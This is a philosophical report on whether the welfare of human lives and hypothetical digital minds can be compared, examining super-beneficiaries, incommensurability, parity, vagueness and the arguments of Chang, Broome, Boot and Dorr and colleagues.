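# Incomparability, Incommensurability and Parity Between Human and Digital Lives

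## How lives are compared, and what a super-beneficiary is

Comparing two lives means judging how well each goes for the one who lives it, and whether one goes better than the other. People often make such judgements, and they usually conclude that one life is better, worse or about as good as the other. Incommensurability, incomparability and parity are possible explanations for cases where none of these answers seems right.

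Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware, if any exist or ever will. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such minds could get vastly more well-being than humans from the same resources, and might therefore have stronger claims to those resources. They add that, on the simplest utilitarian view, humans ought to hand over everything, even if humanity perishes as a result. Such an argument works only if the well-being of digital minds and humans can be ranked together, and it is not obvious that it can.

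### Welfare, outcomes and moral status

Welfare, or well-being (the two words mean the same thing here), is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference between being good and being good for someone or something with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it can still be unclear whether it is good for the giver. Welfare can also be negative. Someone in terrible, unending agony has a life that is worse for them than no life at all. One can assess welfare at a moment or over a whole life, and the comparisons below are between whole lives unless stated otherwise.

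Philosophers have long disputed what welfare consists in. Hedonists hold that it is pleasure and the absence of pain, and desire theorists that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that it is a range of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whose contribution does not depend entirely on the subject's own attitudes. The choice of theory matters a good deal for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would have high welfare on a crude desire theory but might have none on a hedonist one.

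Philosophers also disagree about whether one theory of well-being applies to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single theory covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. Others, including Christine Korsgaard, think humans need one theory and non-humans another. On this second view, we can speak of a kind, meaning a sort of being whose good may be set by its own nature or form of life. Humans may be one kind, and a particular type of digital mind may be another. Two beings of different kinds could then each live well by their own standard, with no obvious connection between the standards.

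Welfare is how well a life goes for its subject, which is different from how good an outcome is overall. An outcome can be better because it contains more lives, shares things out more fairly, or has more beauty, even if no life in it goes any better for its subject. So the claim that a future full of digital minds would be better doesn't imply that a digital life is better for its subject than a human life is. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the notion of "good for me" was itself confused. He thought a person could mean that their pleasure is good, or that their having it is good, but that "for me" adds nothing. The usual reply is that this analysis leaves out what makes welfare a distinct sort of value, which is that it belongs to somebody.

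A being has moral status when there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. For utilitarians, this means little more than including the animal's pleasures and pains in the total. Other philosophers think status can come in degrees that change how much an interest weighs. Shelly Kagan, for instance, holds that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being of higher status. On his view, two beings could have headaches that are equally bad for each of them, and the headache of the being with higher status would still matter more morally.

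### Ranks and amounts, levels and gains

An ordinal comparison puts things in order. A cardinal comparison also measures how much they differ. In a race, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal, and someone can know the order without knowing the times.

Some cardinal scales allow only differences to be compared as ratios, while stronger ones allow this for levels too. Celsius is the weaker kind. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Likewise, saying that one life is twice as good as another requires both a unit of welfare and a meaningful zero. The natural candidate for that zero is a life that is neither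 good nor bad for its subject.

The welfare of two subjects can be compared by level (who is better off) or by gain (who benefits more from some change). Suppose one woman lives in chronic pain and her neighbour lives in comfort, and someone has a spare ticket to an opera that the first woman would hate and the neighbour would love. The woman in pain is worse off, but the neighbour would gain more from the ticket, so knowing their levels does not tell us who would gain more. Moral views differ in which comparison they use. Maximising total welfare in a fixed population requires comparing only gains, whereas putting the worst-off first requires comparing levels.

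Let W_h be the human's welfare and W_d the digital mind's, each on its own scale. The digital mind in situation y is better off than the human in situation x if W_d(y) is a higher level of welfare than W_h(x). The digital mind gains more from moving from y to y′ than the human gains from moving from x to x′ if W_d(y′) − W_d(y) is a bigger benefit than W_h(x′) − W_h(x). Each scale may be sound within its own life without justifying either comparison between the two lives.

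Shulman and Bostrom themselves note that the strength of preferences is hard to compare between agents. Economists commonly use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which builds a person's utility scale from their choices between gambles. Adding a constant to every number on the scale, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves it representing the same choices. The strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and comparing two agents requires something more. To compare gains, we need an exchange rate between units of the digital mind's welfare and units of human welfare. Levels of welfare are sometimes easier to compare, since hardly anyone needs an exchange rate to see that a contented gardener is better off than a prisoner under torture.

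### Words for comparisons that give trouble

Any comparison must be made in some respect, which Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* calls a covering consideration. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, for example, and oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy. Without a covering consideration, the claim that one thing is better than another is incomplete, and so is the claim that the two are incomparable. In comparing human and digital lives, this report always uses how good the life is for its subject as the covering consideration. Comparing lives in this respect requires distinguishing five terms.

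- No common unit: two things may have a ranking, but no number says by how much one is better. Oatmeal may be clearly a better breakfast than cereal, though nobody could say how much better.
- Incommensurable: neither thing is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a person with the prospect of two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.
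- Incomparable: no positive value relation of any sort holds between the two. Someone might think this of spending a bonus on a new car and giving the money to Oxfam, taking everything that matters in the choice together.
- Noncomparable: the covering consideration does not apply to both things, so the question of comparison does not arise. Rotten eggs and the number nine do not compare in tastiness, because a number is not the kind of thing that could have a taste.
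- On a par: the two things are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's example is Mozart and Michelangelo, with respect to creativity.

In the definition of "incomparable", a positive relation is one that specifies how two things stand to each other, such as "better than". "Not better than" isn't positive because it only rules something out. Most philosophers have assumed that there are exactly three basic positive relations (better, worse, equally good). If they are right, things are incommensurable exactly when they are incomparable. Chang thinks that parity is a fourth relation, and she argues that the definition of comparability should not settle the matter in advance. Her example is a person who recognises only "better" and "worse" and is asked which of two identical bowls of ice cream is more delicious. Neither is, so the person concludes that the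 bowls are incomparable. Most of us would say that the person has overlooked equality, and would give reasons for adding it. Somebody who recognises only three relations could be overlooking parity in the same way.

Incommensurable things never have a common unit, because if they did, one would come out ahead or they would tie. But things without a common unit are not always incommensurable, as the oatmeal example shows. Things on a par are incommensurable but not incomparable. Noncomparable things fall outside all these categories, and calling them incommensurable would be misleading, because they were never candidates for ranking. Chang's test for noncomparability is whether a word could apply to the thing at all. "Beautiful" could apply to an ugly building, though it is false that the building is beautiful, whereas "tasty" could not apply to the number nine. Similarly, "faring well or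 badly" presumably could not apply to a pocket calculator, so it would be odd to say that its life is worse than a human's, or that it has a life with zero welfare.

The distinction between parity and incomparability matters because many philosophers hold that a choice can be justified only by comparing the options. On this view, nothing can justify choosing either of two incomparable options, while a choice between two options on a par has at least some basis. The distinction is also why nobody has an undisputed everyday example of incomparability. In an earlier essay, Chang said that she thought no options are incomparable.

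Philosophers use these terms inconsistently. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. In her 1997 *Introduction*, Chang reserved "incommensurable" for things that no common scale of units can measure precisely, the condition listed above as "no common unit", and she has kept to that usage in later work. James Griffin extended the word to cover cases in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), Chang described philosophers as having used the term for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The definitions in the list follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, with "no common unit" added for a situation that the encyclopedia mentions but doesn't name. This report uses these definitions throughout, even when discussing authors who would define the terms differently.

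### The super-beneficiary and the sceptic

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", and a super-patient as "a being with superhuman moral status". These terms replace "utility monster", Robert Nozick's name for imagined creatures who gain enormously more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Shulman and Bostrom thought the name pejorative, and possibly offensive to beings with great needs or extraordinarily good lives. The two new terms distinguish welfare from moral status. A super-patient's headache would count for more than a human's even if it hurt no more. Whether super-patients are possible is controversial, since some philosophers think humans already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it. Shulman and Bostrom mostly set the idea aside, as does this discussion.

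Their definition of a super-beneficiary concerns how much a being gains from resources. The being need not be better off than any human, or even have a good life. A miserable digital mind that would benefit hugely from a little extra electricity qualifies, and an ecstatic one that already has all it can use may not. Suppose that a kilowatt-hour adds 2 points to a person's welfare if spent on them, or 500 points on a digital mind's own scale if spent on it. The digital mind is more efficient only if the exchange rate is above 0.004 human points per digital point. We can't tell whether it is from the 500 alone, because whoever drew up the digital scale could have multiplied every number on it by a thousand.

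*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, uses "super-beneficiary" slightly differently. It describes super-beneficiaries as entities whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's, and its survey question set the bar at more than 1,000 times the capacity of a typical human. A mind with 2,000 times the human capacity that cost a million times as much to run would clear that bar but could well fail Shulman and Bostrom's definition, which is based on efficiency.

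Discussions of super-beneficiaries also sometimes blur the difference between individuals and groups. Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds might come to excel, and the first is that software is quick and easy to copy. A critical commentary written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that this is no evidence that any individual digital mind turns resources into well-being more efficiently than a human does, although large numbers of them would make the total well-being large. The objection seems right, so "super-beneficiary" below always means an individual.

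The dispute is sharpest over single lives. Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the lives of the best-off humans. Shulman and Bostrom think several of their routes could take one digital mind well beyond the human range, for example in the intensity of its pleasures or in its knowledge and achievements. If admirers of a digital life call it far better than the best life any human has lived, the sceptic replies that the two are not comparable, rather than that the digital life is worse or only a little better. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents took roughly this view. They doubted that "1,000 times greater than a human's" means anything when applied to capacity for welfare, and suggested that comparisons across different types of mind may be incoherent or ill-defined.

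That reply is ambiguous. A sceptic who thinks that digital minds have no welfare is claiming noncomparability, and disagrees with Shulman and Bostrom about consciousness or desire, not about comparison. Whether any digital mind has or could have welfare is an open question. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90 per cent chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, but the sample probably over-represents people who take the prospect seriously. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also allows for digital minds with strong desires and little or no conscious experience, whose welfare would be a further puzzle. The claims below about digital welfare apply only if there is some.

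There are three main relations to test between a human life and a digital one. The digital life might be better, perhaps with no common unit to measure by how much, in which case we could still call it "better" but not "a thousand times better". The two lives might be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Or they might be incomparable, so that no positive relation of value holds between them. The human life could also be better, while exact equality between two such different lives would be a remarkable coincidence. The same three relations can hold between benefits, and this is how they bear on Shulman and Bostrom's definition.

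## The case for parity and its rival explanations

Many philosophers think that no two things can be on a par, which would rule out parity between a human life and a digital life. The case for parity begins with what Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls hard cases, where one thing is better in some relevant respects, another is better in others, and it is not obvious how they compare overall. Her examples include a career in accounting and one in skydiving, or an afternoon at a museum and one hiking in the woods.

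Philosophers have usually attributed hard cases to ignorance, incomparability, or the vagueness of words like "better". According to Chang, defenders of all three explanations assume that better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, which she calls the Trichotomy Thesis. She argues against it by elimination, claiming that in some hard cases none of these relations holds, the items are still comparable, and vagueness does not explain the case. She regards this argument as only half of a case for parity, since it allows for a fourth relation without explaining what that relation is.

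### The small-improvement argument

Raz's example of the person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist belongs to what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. As a career for this person, law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law at the original salary.
3. Law with the slightly higher salary is still not better than music.

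So law and music, as first described, are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other. The better-paid legal career is better than the original one, so it would also have to be better than music, but by the third premise it isn't. Similarly, if adding a coin to one of two parcels doesn't make it heavier than the other, the parcels did not weigh the same to begin with.

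The reasoning is older than its use in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of it about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed another in 1974.

If its premises are true, the argument shows that law and music are incommensurable, but not that they are incomparable. That further conclusion also requires the Trichotomy Thesis, which Raz in effect took for granted. The premises can also be challenged. Someone who thinks that law is a little better than music, though nobody can tell, will reject the first. Someone who thinks that "better" has no definite application to such careers will deny that the first and third are both definitely true.

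The same argument applies to lives. Suppose that a digital mind has welfare, that its life and some human's life go well in very different ways, and that neither life seems better for its subject than the other. Now suppose the digital mind has one more pleasant afternoon. If its life still does not seem better than the human's, then the two lives were not equally good to begin with.

### The chaining argument

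To show that incommensurable things can be comparable, Chang uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. Now imagine a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity, then a sculptor slightly worse than that one, and so on, until the series ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Talentlessi is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable.

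Chang then appeals to the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, which says that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart. The next sculptor up differs from Talentlessi only slightly and in one respect, so he must be comparable with Mozart too, and so must the sculptor after him. Repeating this step enough times shows that Michelangelo is also comparable with Mozart. But we supposed that none of the standard relations holds between them, so some other positive relation must hold.

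Chang's argument relies on the thought that a tiny change is too small to make two comparable things incomparable. If there is some evaluative difference between a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law, even a difference of zero, then changing one of them slightly may alter that difference but should not make the two careers incomparable. The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive, meaning that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. That assumption would have let Chang finish in one step, since Talentlessi is comparable with both Mozart and Michelangelo, but she regards it as controversial.

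Chang admits exceptions. If we raise a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the career may acquire a new value, such as membership of the upper class, so that the steps are no longer changes in a single respect. A more important exception concerns comparisons that follow a fixed rule instead of balancing one respect against another. Suppose, as many economists have thought since the 1930s, that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. We might still say that an outcome is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and that outcomes are otherwise incomparable unless everyone is equally well off in both. Let (10, 9) be an outcome in which Ann's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 9. By this rule, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But if Ann's welfare in the second outcome rises from 9 to 10, the result is better than (10, 9),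 so a small change in one respect has made the outcomes comparable.

Because of this exception, Chang's principle applies to a human life and a digital one only if we can balance the goods of one against the goods of the other. A sceptic about super-beneficiaries may well say that we can't.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, thinks the trouble goes much further than Chang's exceptions. He imagines that career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is comparable with B because it is worse in both respects. Raising C's salary one point at a time turns it into A, so by Chang's principle A and B are comparable. But once C's salary passes 5, ranking it against B requires weighing salary against environment, which wasn't necessary before. That C was initially worse than B doesn't tell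 us whether such weighing is possible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Chang could start the series from a career that already has some advantage over B. Boot considers one that scores 6 for salary and 5 for environment. It pays slightly more than B but has a much worse environment, so it seems worse overall. Boot objects that judging it worse already assumes that we can weigh the two goods. If it paid only a few cents more, we could safely call it worse, but only because we could ignore the few cents, which doesn't require weighing them against the environment. Boot calls the inference from negligible amounts to substantial ones the "insignificant amount fallacy". Chang might then choose a career whose advantage is modest but not negligible. Boot answers that the small steps then turn a choice that reason settles into one that it leaves open.

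Boot's position seems weaker here. If B is definitely better than a career with a modest but real salary advantage, then at least one trade-off between salary and environment has an answer. It doesn't follow that they all do, however, and Chang needs an answer at every step up to A. Boot claims only that the chaining argument fails to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, not that they are incomparable.

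Andersson, in *Parity and comparability*, suspects that the principle begs the question. Every difference between two things, he suggests, consists of small differences in single respects. If such differences can never produce incomparability, there is hardly any room left for it, so someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to accept the principle. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that she intends the principle only for certain cases, and that the differences between incomparable things presumably break down into small ones too. She can only urge readers to consider for themselves whether the principle holds for Mozart and Michelangelo. The chaining argument will therefore mostly persuade people who already find such pairs comparable.

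Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) raises a different worry, that the argument is a sorites. The classic sorites starts with a heap of sand and the plausible claim that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Repeating this step eventually implies that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers usually blame the vagueness of "heap". Perhaps "comparable" is also vague, with no sharp point in the series at which the sculptors stop being comparable with Mozart. Each step would then seem harmless, although the series leads from a truth to a falsehood.

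Chang had anticipated the worry. Not every argument of this form is bad. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number gives another, so we can keep adding 1 forever and always get a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "bald", does not come in degrees, although she isn't sure that this settles the matter. She replies to Elson that his argument requires "comparable" to be vague while "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all precise, which she finds implausible. Being comparable means standing in one of a range of relations, so any vagueness in "comparable" must come from one of those relations.

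A believer in incomparability can grant this. It may be vague where the sculptors stop being worse than Mozart and start being incomparable with him. "Worse" is then vague, which makes "comparable" vague too, and inferring that the next sculptor is also comparable with Mozart is no more reliable than inferring that a heap minus one grain is still a heap. Michelangelo need not be a borderline case, because a stretch of borderline sculptors below him is enough. So Chang's reply doesn't seem to defeat the sorites objection, and the chaining argument seems to support parity less strongly than the small-improvement argument supports incommensurability.

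### Rough equality and permissible preferences

James Griffin and Derek Parfit had already suggested that incommensurable things might be comparable. Parfit's example is a literary prize with three candidates, two poets and a novelist. Neither the Novelist nor the First Poet seems worse than the other, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. It does not seem to follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Griffin and Parfit would call the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal. They don't mean that the two are nearly equal or that it hardly matters who wins, because roughly equal candidates can differ greatly in kind and the prize may be important.

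Parfit later spoke of evaluative imprecision and of things being imprecisely equally good. He thought, for instance, that if two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about whether one is worse, or by how much. He held that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts," and not a result of vague concepts or ignorance.

Chang thinks that Parfit departs less than she does from what she calls the standard view. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes this as the view that a scale of units can always measure the differences between cardinally ranked things, and that every ranking uses "better", "worse" and "equally good". As she reads him, Parfit keeps these three relations but allows each a precise and a rough form, so that one thing can be precisely better or only roughly better than another.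 A believer in rough comparison can therefore reject the first claim and keep the second, whereas a believer in parity has to reject both.

This interpretation may not be fair to Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that one of two roughly equal things is better than the other, though nobody can say by how much. But in the literary example, neither writer is worse than the other. According to the encyclopedia, Parfit's notion is too elusive to say exactly how it differs from parity. When comparing lives, it matters whether "roughly equal" means that one life is better by an unmeasurable amount or that neither is better, and the two meanings shouldn't be confused.

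Chang explains parity in terms of the evaluative difference between two things. If one is better, the difference is not zero and favours the better one. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is not zero but favours neither. Erik Carlson, in his paper on defining parity, finds this explanation "sketchy and somewhat obscure". He proposes instead to define parity using only the three standard relations, which would make it much less mysterious.

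Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of preferences. He starts from the fitting-attitudes account of value, on which to be valuable is to be something it is fitting to favour. On his analysis, X is better than Y when rationality requires us to prefer X, and they are equally good when it requires us to be indifferent. They are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Two people who know all the facts about law and music could then have opposite preferences without either being mistaken.

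This gives a simple account of the small improvement. Everyone must prefer the better-paid legal career to the original legal career, but it is permissible to prefer music to either of them. The analysis also allows for many more than four relations. Given two things, we can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes, and any combination of these responses may be permissible, as long as at least one is. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 patterns. Both preferences are permissible in four of the 15, and parity as Rabinowicz defines it covers all four. If the only permissible response is to have none of these attitudes, the two things would be natural candidates for incomparability.

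Rabinowicz drew on work by Joshua Gert, who denied that parity is a new basic relation. Chang defends her view against Gert in *Parity, interval value, and choice* and offers a proof that we cannot model parity by giving each thing an interval of value.

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) raises an objection to Rabinowicz's analysis, on which X is at least as good as Y when we must either prefer X or be indifferent. Suppose that both responses are permissible and no others are. Then X is at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X, but X isn't better than Y, because we aren't required to prefer it. That sounds like a contradiction, since "better" seems to mean "at least as good, and not the other way round". Rabinowicz appears willing to accept this result. Those who don't accept it could still use permissible preferences as a sign of parity without taking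 parity to consist in them.

### Ignorance

Donald Regan objected to Raz that, in every hard case, one of the standard relations may hold without our knowing which. The objection is natural because the small-improvement argument works best with very different things, which are also the hardest to compare correctly. Maybe all we can reasonably conclude about law and music is that we aren't sure how they compare.

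Chang begins by supposing that a sharp, full-bodied coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a soothing jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original, but not better than the coffee. You seem to be in a position to know this, because the question is only which drink tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan objected that you may have forgotten the taste of the coffee by the time you drink the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang suggests replacing the drinks with two dresses, which you can look at side by side.

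Someone could accept this for tastes and still think that ignorance explains the more important hard cases. Chang therefore imagines an appointments committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing to date. The members read everything, argue at length, and ask for opinions from around the world. They conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other, and they take their research to be positive evidence for this conclusion, not a sign that they are uncertain. Anyone who thinks they must be wrong needs to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

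Neither example helps much with human and digital lives. Nobody has lived both, so nobody can compare them with the authority of someone who has tasted both the coffee and the tea. Nor can a committee read a complete record of what it is like to be a digital mind. If we can't tell whether a digital life or a human one goes better, ignorance is a much more plausible explanation than it is for the coffee and the tea, at least until we know far more about digital minds.

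Another version of the small-improvement argument requires no judgement about any particular pair, only the assumption that one extra dollar can never take a career from being worse than a very different career to being better than it. If a legal career pays so little that it is worse than a career in music, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better, then at some salary it must be neither worse nor better. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better. A one-dollar difference would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption. So at that salary none of the standard relations holds.

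This version avoids the charge that we have misjudged an example. But the thought about dollars looks much like the thought about grains of sand, so someone who suspects that "better" is vague will find this version no more convincing.

### Vagueness

Chang acknowledges that most writers on hard cases explain them by indeterminacy, especially vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly aren't, and others are borderline. Counting a borderline man's hairs won't settle whether he is bald, because the word has no precise boundary. "Better career" may be similar. It can be made more precise in many ways, which weigh salary, satisfaction and security differently. Law is better than music on some of these ways and worse on others. One of the three standard relations holds on each, so it is true that one of the three holds, but no single relation holds on every way of making the phrase precise,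 so it is indeterminate which one does.

Vagueness also offers an explanation of what goes wrong in the small-improvement argument. However we make "better" precise, at least one premise is false: the first if either law or music is better, and the third if they are equally good. But which premise is false depends on how we make the word precise, so no premise is definitely false, and we may be tempted to accept them all.

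John Broome goes further and argues that, given vagueness, nothing can be incommensurable. Line up legal careers from dreadful to superb and compare each with a single musical career. The dreadful ones are worse than music and the superb ones are better. Suppose that between them there is a zone of careers that are definitely incommensurable with music. The zone should have vague edges, so near the top there should be a career for which it is indeterminate whether it is better than music or still in the zone. Now Broome introduces his collapsing principle:

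If it is false that Y is better than X, and it is not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

A borderline career at the upper edge is either better than music or incommensurable with it, so music is not better than that career. It is indeterminate whether the career is better than music, so it is not false that it is. The principle then implies that the career is better than music, which means it is not a borderline case after all. The same reasoning applies to any other career at the upper edge, and parallel reasoning applies at the lower edge. A zone of definite incommensurability would therefore need sharp boundaries. Broome thinks the boundaries are obviously vague, so he concludes that there is no such zone.

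The collapsing principle has some appeal. If there is something to be said for ranking X above Y, and nothing for ranking Y above X, then X seems to have the advantage. But Dorr and colleagues offer a counterexample about weight. A sculptor is enlarging a bronze statue by soldering a bronze crown on to it. Partway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. Let the old bronze be the bronze the statue started with, and the total bronze be the old bronze plus the crown.

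It is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the old bronze, and the old bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so by the collapsing principle the statue is heavier than the old bronze. It is also indeterminate whether the total bronze is heavier than the statue, and the statue is certainly not heavier than the total bronze, so by the same principle the total bronze is heavier than the statue. Together, these results imply that some of the crown is part of the statue and some of it is not, which nobody has any reason to believe.

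Carlson, Elson and Johan Gustafsson have published other counterexamples. Cristian Constantinescu has defended the principle or a version of it, as have Andersson and Anders Herlitz together. Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion, but find principles of this sort less plausible than the conclusion itself. Chang objects separately that Broome assumes we can always order careers so that each is closer than the last to being definitely better. A small change may bring in a new value, or upset a balance and make a career worse.

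Vagueness might explain hard cases even if Broome's argument fails. Andersson and Elson argue that it is the simpler explanation. Everybody agrees that some comparisons are vague, so if vagueness accounts for the hard cases, we don't need a fourth relation.

Chang replies that hard cases and borderline cases feel different, and that we settle them differently. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, we are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. But the committee members are inclined to judge that Aye is not more talented than Bea, without also being inclined to judge that she is. Suppose Jack and Jill must each put Herbert in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". Each could flip a coin, and if they chose different piles they wouldn't really disagree. But if Jack puts Mozart in the pile for artists more creative than Michelangelo, and Jill does not, they do disagree,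 and a coin would not settle who is right. According to Chang, an arbitrary decision in a hard case leaves the original question open, and she calls what is left a "resolutional remainder".

Chang gives a courtroom example as well. Suppose there is statistical evidence that John committed a tort and individual evidence that he did not, and we are unsure which is stronger. Declaring the statistical evidence stronger would not make it so. She also claims that, over a series of choices, hard cases permit us to end up with something worse than we could have had, whereas cases of vagueness do not.

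One could answer that evaluative words are both vague and open to endless dispute, so that even borderline cases call for argument. Chang says that all existing accounts of vagueness let us settle borderline cases arbitrarily, and that anyone who wants a different sort of vagueness has to explain it. Dorr and colleagues argue that ordinary vagueness raises the same questions. Imagine a long series of careers, alternating between law and music, in which each pair of neighbours seems to be a hard case, but the last career is excellent and the first is poor. It seems wrong to say of any career that it is good while the one just before it is not. Yet if this is never true, then if the last career is good, the first is too.

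That is a sorites, so "good career" must be vague. But people argue as seriously about which careers are good as about which are better, and few would settle either question by tossing a coin. This is a strong reply. If a question about a vague word can remain open after a coin toss, the fact that a comparison remains open is little evidence of anything other than vagueness.

### The case for universal comparability

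Dorr and colleagues don't rest their own case on vagueness. They defend a principle about all comparative expressions, including "funnier", "healthier" and "more unequal" as well as "better", and they call it Comparability:

If each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other.

The condition about being "at least as F as itself" excludes things to which the word does not apply. The square root of two isn't as tall as itself, because it has no height, so the principle doesn't imply anything about whether it is taller than the Eiffel Tower. The principle therefore allows noncomparability, but not incommensurability, and hence not parity. The case for the principle assumes the more familiar logic of comparatives, such as the transitivity of "better than", and the classical principle that every claim is either true or not true.

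Their simplest evidence is that certain inferences sound impeccable. For example, if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. But if the papers were on a par, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Similarly, if I spoke no more eloquently than you did, then you spoke at least as eloquently as I did. These inferences sound just as good with invented adjectives, so their appeal doesn't come from what we know about papers or speeches.

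A believer in parity might say that the inferences work only because we assume, whenever we compare two things, that one of the standard relations holds. Dorr and colleagues test this suggestion with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". If the suggestion were right, this sentence should seem as odd to someone who thinks the papers are incommensurable as a remark about Ryan's Ferrari would to someone who thinks Ryan has no car, but it doesn't seem odd at all.

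Their other main argument concerns chains of incommensurable things. Suppose a musical career is incommensurable with a legal career, and remains so if the musician's salary rises by $10. Then the legal career links two musical careers that differ by $10. The same should be true at any salary, given a suitable legal career, so we can get from a terrible musical career to a wonderful one by steps between incommensurable careers. But it also seems obvious that any good career is better than any career that isn't good. If so, a good career is never incommensurable with one that isn't, and no chain can pass from one group to the other. It would follow that either every career is good or none is, which is absurd.

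One could reply that chains break at the boundary between good careers and the rest. But it is hard to see why they would, since trading salary against satisfaction is no easier there than elsewhere. Chains would also have to break between very good and merely good careers, between extremely good and very good ones, and so on, until little incommensurability was left.

The other escape is to deny that a good career is always better than one that isn't good, as Gustafsson did in 2020 in work on population ethics. Suppose that a good career is one that is better than a particular benchmark career. Music is on a par with the benchmark, so it isn't good. Law is slightly better than the benchmark, so it is good. But as we saw in Raz's example, a small improvement on the benchmark need not be better than music. Law can therefore be good, and music not good, without law being better than music.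 Anyone who accepts the small-improvement argument has a reason to expect this.

The inference may sound obvious because, when we confidently call one thing good and another not good, they are usually far enough apart for the first to be better. Dorr and colleagues answer that the general claim sounds just as obvious. For example, it sounds right that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy. Each side therefore has to explain away something that sounds right, and it is unclear which has more to explain. But Dorr and colleagues seem to have the edge, because they have to explain away only the judgements in hard cases, and vagueness explains those fairly well.

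However, their argument could establish only so much about lives, because the principle requires the comparative to mean the same thing throughout. A seminar is as long as itself, and so is Fifth Avenue, but neither is longer than the other, because "long" refers to time in one case and distance in the other. If there were one standard of faring well for humans and another for digital minds, "this life goes better than that one" might be ambiguous in the same way. The principle would then imply that human lives are comparable with one another, and digital lives with one another, but not that any human life is comparable with any digital one.

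### What hangs on the dispute

Suppose that there is a single standard, that digital minds have welfare, and that some digital life and some human life form a hard case. If the explanation is ignorance, one life is better or they are equally good, and somebody who knew enough could say which. If it is vagueness, one of these relations still holds, but it is indeterminate which, so the claim that the digital life is better is neither definitely true nor definitely false. If the lives are on a par, it is false that the digital life is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good.

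Suppose an admirer of digital minds insists that the digital life is better than the human's, and a sceptic insists that it isn't. If the lives are on a par, the admirer is therefore wrong and the sceptic is right. If "better" is vague, both are going beyond the facts. Vagueness also allows them to agree on a more precise meaning of "better life" and accept the resulting ranking, since no fact about welfare forbids the choice. Parity doesn't allow this, because a ranking they stipulated would answer a different question from the one they were asking.

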